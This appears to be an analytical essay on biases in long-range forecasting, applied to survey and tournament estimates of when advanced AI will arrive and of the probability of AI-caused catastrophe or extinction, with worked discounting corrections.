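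Experts may also be too optimistic about their own technologies. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* found this tendency among people who rated themselves as top experts on a topic in large surveys of German experts in 1993 and Austrian experts in 1998. Tichy attributes it to their personal involvement and to underestimating how hard it is to turn an idea into a product people use. The paper came only a few years after the Austrian survey, so the evidence is probably mostly a comparison with less specialised experts rather than with what eventually happened.

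This kind of optimism would make technology forecasts too early even if forecasters did not discount the future. It would also be consistent with the accuracy of Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear specialists, who were studying other people's weapons programmes rather than promoting their own.

### One year, ten years, twenty-five years

Good forecasters can predict events about a year ahead better than chance. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, measured how well people distinguished events that happened from events that did not. According to an unpublished report that Open Philanthropy cites, ordinary forecasters were close to chance about 375 days before a question closed, while superforecasters were well above chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Forecasts over such periods are also fairly well calibrated, except that they tend to overestimate the probability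 of unscheduled events.

At ten years, forecasters can still beat simple benchmarks on slow-changing subjects, but they are usually wrong about the date of a new technology. The geopolitical forecasts show almost no bias toward high or low probabilities at this horizon, and there is too little evidence to tell whether forecasts with points at stake do. If forecasters discount at 3 percent, as in the earlier example, their ten-year forecasts would be only 2.5 percentage points too high, and a researcher would need nearly 1,000 independent events to detect that gap with reasonable confidence.

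At 25 years the same forecasters would be 10.6 points too high, and about 85 independent events would be enough. Tetlock and colleagues had 82 questions at that horizon, but many were related, including several about Russia's borders, and their forecasters had no reason to discount. Nobody has a comparable set of 25-year forecasts from people competing for points or money, so only theory supports the idea that discounting distorts such forecasts more than short ones.

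Individual forecasts at 25 years contain a lot of random error, even when they aren't systematically biased. Averaging many people's answers reduces this error, though not a bias that everyone shares, and Tetlock and colleagues found that it improved accuracy most at this horizon.

Beyond 25 years there are only extrapolations. Tetlock and colleagues extended their error curves and estimated that after slightly more than 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50 percent every time. They estimated that the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after a century. But answering 50 percent is a very low standard for rare events, since answering zero every time would have easily beaten it over the first 25 years.

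Extending the curves for PredictionBook and Metaculus gives very different estimates of when forecasts become almost worthless, depending on the type of curve. One type puts that point at about 18 years on PredictionBook and 3.6 years on Metaculus. Another, which fits the data nearly as well, puts it at less than a day on PredictionBook and about 75 days on Metaculus. The 50- and 100-year forecasts of nuclear war that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1997 will allow a direct test, but they don't come due until 2047 and 2097.

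## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

The arrival of advanced AI has no scheduled date, so any of the distortions described so far could affect forecasts of it, though not all in the same direction. Suppose a researcher believes there is an even chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2060, 34 years away, and that the hazard rate is constant. If she gets credit for her forecast only when the machines arrive, and discounts that credit at 3 percent a year, Hoga and Lehmann's theorem implies that her best strategy is to report an even chance within 14 years. If the event's distance instead makes it seem less likely to her, and she sets the hazard rate a tenth too low, she will report an even chance within almost 38 years.

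Impatience for credit should make forecast dates too early, while a tendency to treat distant events as unlikely should make them too late. Nobody can score these forecasts until advanced AI arrives, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts of smaller advances that have already been resolved and from how people's answers change depending on the question asked.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)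 reports that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the panel's overall even-chance dates are later. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it does arrive lowers the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 from 50 to 40 percent. Their 75 percent probability by 2065, which rests on the same assumption, falls to 60 percent, so their even-chance date is in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because the medians of two separate answers need not come from the same people.

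The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Croxton (2026) reported the same month, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

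Time preference cannot explain why the AI Futures Project's dates are so early. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 50 percent chance of happening before 2028 does best to report about 50.5 percent if she discounts at 3 percent a year, and only about 55 percent if she discounts at 33 percent. The Institute's experts gave roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so the two groups must disagree about AI itself, particularly about how much it will speed up its own development. The experts also answered six months earlier, before some of the evidence that changed the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues.

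### "By what year?" and "what is the chance?"

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. One milestone in the survey was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone used it.

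Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the chance that machines would reach the milestone within fixed periods, typically 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the others how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both sets of answers describe the same relationship between time and probability, so a respondent who sees a 50 percent chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take to reach 50 percent.

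People who estimated probabilities for fixed years put a 50 percent chance of reaching the milestone 34 years away, while people who estimated years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The two groups were assigned at random, so their answers should have been similar. With constant hazard rates, these answers would imply a 33 percent and a 56 percent chance, respectively, of reaching the milestone within 20 years.

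This gap may arise because respondents adjust too little from their first answer. A respondent given fixed years probably starts with a low chance for the first ten years. If she raises it too little for 20 and 50 years, the date at which she gives a 50 percent chance will be late. A respondent given fixed probabilities starts with the year in which the chance reaches 10 percent, which is fairly near. If she moves too little from that year, her date for a 50 percent chance will be early. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same questions in reverse order. Impatience does not explain the gap, because nobody was going to score the answers and both groups were judging the same event.

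The fixed-probability version also asks a question that people with some beliefs can't answer. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that machines will never reach the milestone cannot name a year by which the chance of success reaches 90 percent. If she names one anyway, the whole curve fitted to her answers may be too early.

Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weighted both equally. The combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that question wording shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of advanced AI stays the same.

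### Every task, or every occupation

Changing the milestone had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues asked another group, of 774 people, about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave an even chance of this only by 2116, 69 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 had also found gaps of more than 60 years. These gaps are surprising because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

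The questions did differ in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume no major disruption to science. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Some may also have thought about when employers would actually replace workers, although they were told not to.

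If thinking about specific jobs caused much of the gap, the result fits poorly with the theory that people judge distant events less likely because they think about them abstractly. By that theory, thinking concretely should have made automation seem more likely, but the people who had just pictured surgeons and truck drivers gave much later dates. Perhaps picturing a specific job made them think of the obstacles to automating it.

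The date of 2116 also depends on how the researchers processed the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. If the last date a respondent was asked about was 50 years away, her probabilities after about 2073 come only from the shape of the fitted curve.

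In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average expert answered 23 percent, which the Institute at first presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that someone who is 99 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose a scenario and someone who is only 51 percent sure of it will both answer "30 percent". The Institute changed its wording. Its 2026 question about AGI did ask for a probability, but the date in question is when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives.

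### Within a lifetime, or always twenty years away

People sometimes dismiss AI forecasts because, they say, forecasters always expect AI within their own lifetimes or in about twenty years. One well-known example is from Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, and in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by around 2010. All three predictions appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), but this website collects only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it cannot show how common such predictions were.

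In 1972 Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London. Most thought human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), so they did not expect it before 2022. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a later poll of experts. The median date by which they gave it an even chance of arriving was between 2040 and 2050, then about three decades away.

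In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 dated predictions to test whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just before the end of their own expected lives, and whether they tend to predict that it is about 20 years away. They found no evidence of the first tendency. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the second. But people who publish a date may not be typical, because someone who expects AI in two centuries has little reason to announce it.

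Wanting credit for being right could still lead people to predict AI within their lifetimes, despite Armstrong and Sotala's result. Suppose a 45-year-old expects to live another 35 years, values credit equally at any time before she dies, and does not care about it afterwards. If she believes there is an even chance of AI within 34 years, then by the theorem she should ignore every case in which it arrives after her death. She would report an even chance within about 14 years, well before the end of her life. A 65-year-old with the same belief and 15 years left would report about seven years. If this incentive affects forecasts, older forecasters should therefore give earlier dates than younger ones with the same beliefs.

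A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that advanced AI is twenty years away. If the hazard rate is constant at 3.4 percent a year, there is always an even chance that AI will arrive within the next twenty years, and a one in eight chance that sixty years will pass without it. However, a forecaster who was unsure of the rate in 1965 should have lowered their estimate as the decades passed without an arrival.

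### What has resolved

Some AI questions on Metaculus ask for a date instead of a probability. As of 2021, seven of 41 such questions had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. Five of those six resolved before the date by which forecasters gave the event a 25 percent chance of happening. The surprisingly-early bias would produce the same pattern even if people did not underestimate AI, so these results are not strong evidence that they do.

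Counting all 41 questions removes the problem. Forecasters had given 11 of them at least a 25 percent chance of resolving by then. Their forecasts implied that roughly six to eight of the 11 would resolve, but only four did. Metaculus also had 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a deadline, usually within a few months. Forecasters expected about 17 of these developments, and 11 happened. On 16 questions that asked for a number, such as a benchmark score, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. If anything, forecasters in 2021 expected faster progress than actually occurred.

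Since then, forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI questions that had come due by then, including this one, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent.

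More recent forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The table draws on surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, including *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and on Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes about AI and is a member of the Institute's panel. His article is also the source for the newest AI Impacts survey, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers.

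| Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 | Solved one in September 2026 |
| Experts, 2025 | 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030 | 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
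| Experts, April–May 2026 | By the end of 2026, AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

Progress reached or approached each of these forecasts before its deadline, so the surprisingly-early bias affects this list too, but the gaps are hard to dismiss. If the median of 2054 had been correct, there would have been only a small chance of success within two years, and the FrontierMath forecast was off by 62 points three months before its deadline.

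A survey about 2025 gives a fairer sample, because all its questions came due at the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. These forecasters expected human-level AI early, with a median date of 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected it by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

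Some forecasts have also been too early. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75 percent. However, the scenario used the year its writers considered most likely, and the dates by which they thought there was a 50 percent chance were later. Todd found that AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Promising fast progress may help these leaders attract investors and staff, whether or not they discount the future.

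Differences in time horizon may help reconcile this record with people's general tendency to overestimate the chance of unscheduled events. The Metaculus questions with deadlines covered a median of 77 days, whereas forecasts in the 2022 tournament extended about three years and those of the AI researchers extended decades. People who adjust too little for the length of a period could overestimate the chance of an event within a few months and underestimate it over several years.

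The late forecasts also share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Todd also admits to treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as a small step, when it may take about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. A mistake like this can lead a forecaster to predict progress that is too slow on every benchmark.

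Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a few years have recently been too late more often than too early. Impatience for credit would produce the opposite error, but this doesn't show that the events' distance in time was the cause. The pattern is also a weak reason to suspect that dates around 2050 are too late. Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmarks still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much further a system must go after it has passed the benchmarks.

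### News, or less time to wait

Dates for advanced AI have moved much earlier since 2022. Some of this might happen without any news, if an event seems more real, and so more likely, as it draws nearer. In a consistent forecast, the passage of time has the opposite effect. Let F(t) be the chance a forecaster gives to arrival by date t. If date s comes and the technology has not arrived, and she has learned nothing else, her new chance for t is

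(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

This is never higher than F(t), so waiting alone can make her even-chance date later but never earlier. If a consistent forecaster moves her date earlier, she must have new information.

In the AI Impacts surveys, news seems to have caused most of the change in forecasts. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060, even though six years had passed. By the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved another 13 years, to 2047. If forecasts had changed because the event felt nearer, the change should have been steadier.

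*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a group of people who were asked the same questions in 2016 and 2019. The year by which they gave advanced AI an even chance of arriving was 2062 in the first survey and 2076 in the second. They had put the chance of arrival by 2025 at less than 1 percent, so three years without it should have left their date almost unchanged. Instead, the date moved 14 years later, the opposite of what we would expect if nearness makes an event seem likelier. In new samples of researchers, the date moved only from 2058 to 2060, so the larger shift may partly reflect how unstable individual answers are.

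In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 8 is "the technology of the century", such as electricity. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. By the second survey, AI had nine months less to reach a given level by 2040, so the rise suggests that forecasters were responding to news about AI, unless 2040 simply felt closer.

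The AI Futures Project's revisions are the easiest to trace because it publishes its reasons every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date by which one forecaster saw a 50% chance of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give it up. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. By November, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Previously, even the most optimistic of them had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

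Less than three months had passed, so the event was hardly any closer. The main cause was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, all of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such a large effect by November at 4 percent or less.

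Forecasters can revise in response to news and still revise too much. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its report covered a single company. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the evidence into a date and got results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Sentinel's revision became public nine days later and may be a response to the same evidence rather than an independent sign that advanced AI is near.

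### When AI models do the forecasting

AI models also make forecasts, and their dates tend to be too late. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They described many of these to six AI models without revealing the results, and asked in which month each advance would become public. On advances from after the models' training data ended, every model's median error was late, by between four months for Llama 3.3 and 26 months for GPT-4o. For GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, it was six and a half months.

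These errors are not good evidence of a bias, because every advance the models were asked to date had already happened. Suppose some advances each have an even chance of happening within five years, and a model correctly gives five years as the median for each. If the test includes only the advances that happen in the first two years, every forecast will look at least three years too late.

Other results suggest that the models do have trouble with dates. In a separate test on 100 AI-related advances, people who saw the same background information as GPT-4o came closer to the right month. Selection affected the people and the model equally, although some people may have half-remembered the events despite being told to skip any they recognised. The models' late forecasts don't seem to come from general pessimism either. When Wu and colleagues asked whether an advance would happen by a certain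 date, GPT-5.4 leaned towards yes, but was right only about half the time.

Questions about events that have not yet happened avoid the selection problem, as long as researchers eventually score all of them. Wu and colleagues have begun to collect such questions. In one, they told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI can use a computer, was 79.6 percent as of April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

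## Probabilities of catastrophe from AI

Forecasters get some feedback on their predictions of AI progress, because many questions about benchmarks resolve within a few years, but almost none on their predictions of a catastrophe caused by AI. Those predictions concern a single event that has never happened, and some run to 2100 or beyond. Governments and companies must decide what to do about the risk long before anyone learns the outcome.

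There is no useful base rate either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in n periods has a chance of about 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next. People have survived the last 100 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of about 1 percent that natural causes will wipe them out in the next one. That reasoning works only for dangers that have stayed much the same, and advanced AI is new. Applied to the four years since ChatGPT's release, the rule would give a 17 percent chance of an AI catastrophe next year, only because the record is so short.

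Even in 2100, it will be hard to tell which forecasts of human extinction by that year were accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 3 percent chance of extinction and another gives 0.4 percent. If people survive, the first will have given a 97 percent chance to what happened and the second 99.6 percent, which is far too small a difference to show who was right. Because only survivors can check the forecasts, they will always find that extinction did not happen, and even correct forecasts will look too high.

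### The 2022 tournament

The most detailed forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the 2022 tournament whose questions about AI progress appeared in the last section. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, "catastrophe" meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10 percent of people within five years, and "extinction" meant that it reduced the human population to below 5,000.

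The table gives the median answers of the superforecasters and of the 30 or so AI experts. The last three columns show the yearly hazard rate those answers imply for each period.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year to 2030 | Per year, 2031–50 | Per year, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
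| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

These answers do not appear to reflect time-window insensitivity. If the superforecasters had spread their 2.13 percent evenly over the century, they would have put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.22 percent, but their forecast was about one-twentieth of that. In three of the four rows, the hazard rate is highest from 2031 to 2050 and then falls. This pattern is coherent if the main danger comes when AI first becomes very capable, and if surviving those years suggests that people have learned to control it.

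The superforecasters' extinction forecasts are harder to interpret. Their hazard rate for extinction rises nearly fivefold after 2050, while the rate for catastrophe falls slightly. Extinction therefore makes up about 4 percent of the catastrophe risk before 2050 and 25 percent afterwards. Perhaps they thought that only a much more advanced AI could kill almost everyone. But the medians may come from different people, and few people can reliably tell a 0.03 percent chance from a 0.3 percent one. According to comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters' first answers about extinction by 2030 ranged from exactly 0, which implies certainty that it won't happen, to 21.9 percent.

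After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered. The superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, which would account for 0.13 of their 0.225 percentage points. The remainder implies about a 0.11 percent chance of extinction if AGI comes later or never, so these answers are also consistent with each other.

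Even when both groups assumed the same arrival date, the experts thought extinction six times as likely as the other group did, so the groups disagree about more than dates.

### Adding and dropping a time limit

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Question | People | Median | Mean |
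|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Dropping the time limit left the median unchanged and raised the mean by 1.8 percentage points. Given the spread of answers, the true difference could be from about zero to 4 points. A small difference is reasonable, since respondents mostly expected advanced AI well within a century and may have placed nearly all the danger in that period. But people who paid no attention to the time limit would also have given nearly equal answers. A version of the question with a limit of 10 or 30 years could distinguish between the two explanations.

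The third question had a larger effect, and the answers to it are incoherent. People gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI by any route, even though the second includes the first. They probably did so because the question described a specific way for the disaster to happen, an effect that Tversky and Koehler had found in other judgements.

Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions name no mechanism and do not say what the AI could do or when. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, agrees in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that the answers are only rough estimates. She also reports that researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. It is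 therefore unlikely that the result came from worried researchers answering more often than others, but 5 percent may also be what people say when they have no settled view.

### Estimates from 2026

Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely an AI catastrophe was under two assumptions about progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median expert forecasts of 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the forecasts for the same dates are 1, 5 and 10 percent. These imply a hazard rate of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. The risk starts high, unlike in the XPT, as it should if the dangerous technology arrives almost at once.

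Other recent figures cover different events and very different periods. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers that 59 people gave before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the average forecast on Metaculus as of March 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects recent statements by individual AI researchers. The last column of the table shows each probability spread evenly over its period.

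| Who | Event | Period | Probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, assuming slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Expert panel, assuming rapid progress | The same | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Metaculus users | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction | To 2100 | About 3% | 0.04% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% | 0.4% |
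| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 70% | 33% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% | Unknown |

Hubinger's 10 percent is lower than the safety leaders' 25 percent, but at a constant rate it would come to 54 percent by 2100. A constant rate is probably the wrong assumption, since someone who expects the danger to be greatest in the next decade might think the risk is small after that. Irving's figure has no stated period, so it can't be compared with the others. The safety leaders are also a poor guide to expert opinion in general, because people who think the risk is small seldom make a career of reducing it. Even among the safety leaders, answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

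The definition of a disaster can affect a probability estimate as much as the period it covers. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, a category that included financial losses of more than $100 billion. The panel's experts gave at most a 1 percent chance by 2030 to a much more severe outcome, the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

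### A warning can come true early

Hoga and Lehmann expect time preference to inflate risk forecasts in many fields, from bank loans to pandemics, because a forecaster who predicts a bad event can be proved right as soon as it happens, while one who predicts that it won't happen must wait until the forecast period ends.

This argument does not apply to most of the figures above. Nobody scored the answers to the AI Impacts surveys. In the XPT, rewards for forecasts beyond 2030 depended on how well participants predicted one another's answers, which the organisers could check without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened. Researchers and commentators who warn in public more plausibly have this incentive, since a serious accident would quickly make them look perceptive.

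But they would gain that reputation, or escape blame for missing a disaster, only if the accident left an audience.

### Nobody collects after extinction

A forecaster who expects no score after extinction gives that outcome no weight when choosing her forecast. By the odds formula given earlier, her best report is zero, even if she believes extinction is nearly certain. She will be alive to receive a score only if extinction does not happen, so a higher forecast can only lower it.

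Bets fail in the same way. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct by 2100 is worthless to any buyer, so its price can't be used to estimate the risk. At a 3 percent discount rate, a ticket that pays $100 at the end of 2100 if humanity survives is worth $11.22 today to someone certain of survival and $10.10 to someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction. An error of about 0.14 percentage points in the assumed discount rate would hide that difference, and nobody knows a trader's discount rate over 74 years that precisely.

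Most forecasters would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but the forecasting site might not, and its points might no longer matter to anyone. If a forecaster thinks there is only an even chance that anyone would reward her afterwards, the odds she reports should be half of what they would otherwise be. This payout problem therefore lowers the reported odds, while time preference raises them, and which effect is larger depends on how bad the disaster is.

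### Smaller disasters and false alarms

Payment is still possible after a smaller disaster, so time preference could have its full effect on forecasts of one. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035.

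A yes would therefore probably come many years before a no. Suppose a forecaster expected roughly this timing, was paid on resolution, and discounted the payment at 3 percent a year. If she reported 62 percent only because that maximized the expected present value of her payment, she would have believed the chance was about 52 percent. There is no evidence that the panel's experts did this, but a ten-point gap is large enough to matter to an insurer.

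False alarms also hurt forecasters, mainly those who give high probabilities for short periods. If a forecaster says there is a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years and humanity survives them, the forecaster gave only a 30 percent chance to what happened. A sceptic who said 1 percent gave it 99 percent, more than three times as much, and the public will probably remember that. Williams's estimate applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown, so people might still disagree about whether it had failed.

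Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 runs almost no risk of looking foolish, since nobody can call the forecast a false alarm while the forecaster is alive. Fear of embarrassment may therefore lead people who want to sound a warning to choose a distant date, though impatience for credit would push them toward a nearer one.

### Correcting a reported 10 percent

To see how much time preference could matter for a long-range forecast of catastrophe, suppose a forecaster reports a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100, 74 years away. She expects to be rewarded when the question resolves, whether or not the catastrophe happens, and discounts future rewards at 3 percent a year. She thinks that if the catastrophe happens, it is equally likely to happen in any year of that period.

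A score for a yes then has an average weight of 0.40 and a score for a no has a weight of 0.11. Her reported odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111, so

believed odds = 0.111 × 0.11 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.030

which is a probability of 2.9 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other discount rates and other beliefs about timing.

| Discount rate | Equally likely in any year to 2100 | Only before 2051 | Only after 2050 |
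|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 7.9% |
| 3% | 2.9% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

These are the largest corrections that the theory allows at each rate, because they assume that she cares only about her score and calculates her best report exactly. At the experimental average of 33 percent a year, the same method would give a belief of about one in 15 billion, and someone who believed that would be unlikely to report 10 percent.

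The payout problem can cancel or reverse the correction. Suppose the discount rate is 3 percent and the catastrophe is equally likely in any year. If the forecaster sees a 27 percent chance that anyone would reward her after a catastrophe, the two effects cancel, and a report of 10 percent matches her belief. If she sees only a 10 percent chance of being rewarded, the same report implies a belief of 23 percent. The correction cannot be applied to extinction, because a forecaster who cared only about her score would never report 10 percent.

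At a discount rate of 3 percent, and with the event's timing spread evenly over the period, discounting multiplies the odds by 3.7. In the XPT, the experts' odds of a catastrophe by 2100 were 6.3 times the superforecasters', and their odds of extinction were 8.1 times as high. The correction is not trivial compared with these gaps, but it cannot explain them, because both groups had the same incentives. If they had discounted at the same rate and expected the same timing, correcting for discounting would lower both medians and leave the ratio of their odds unchanged.

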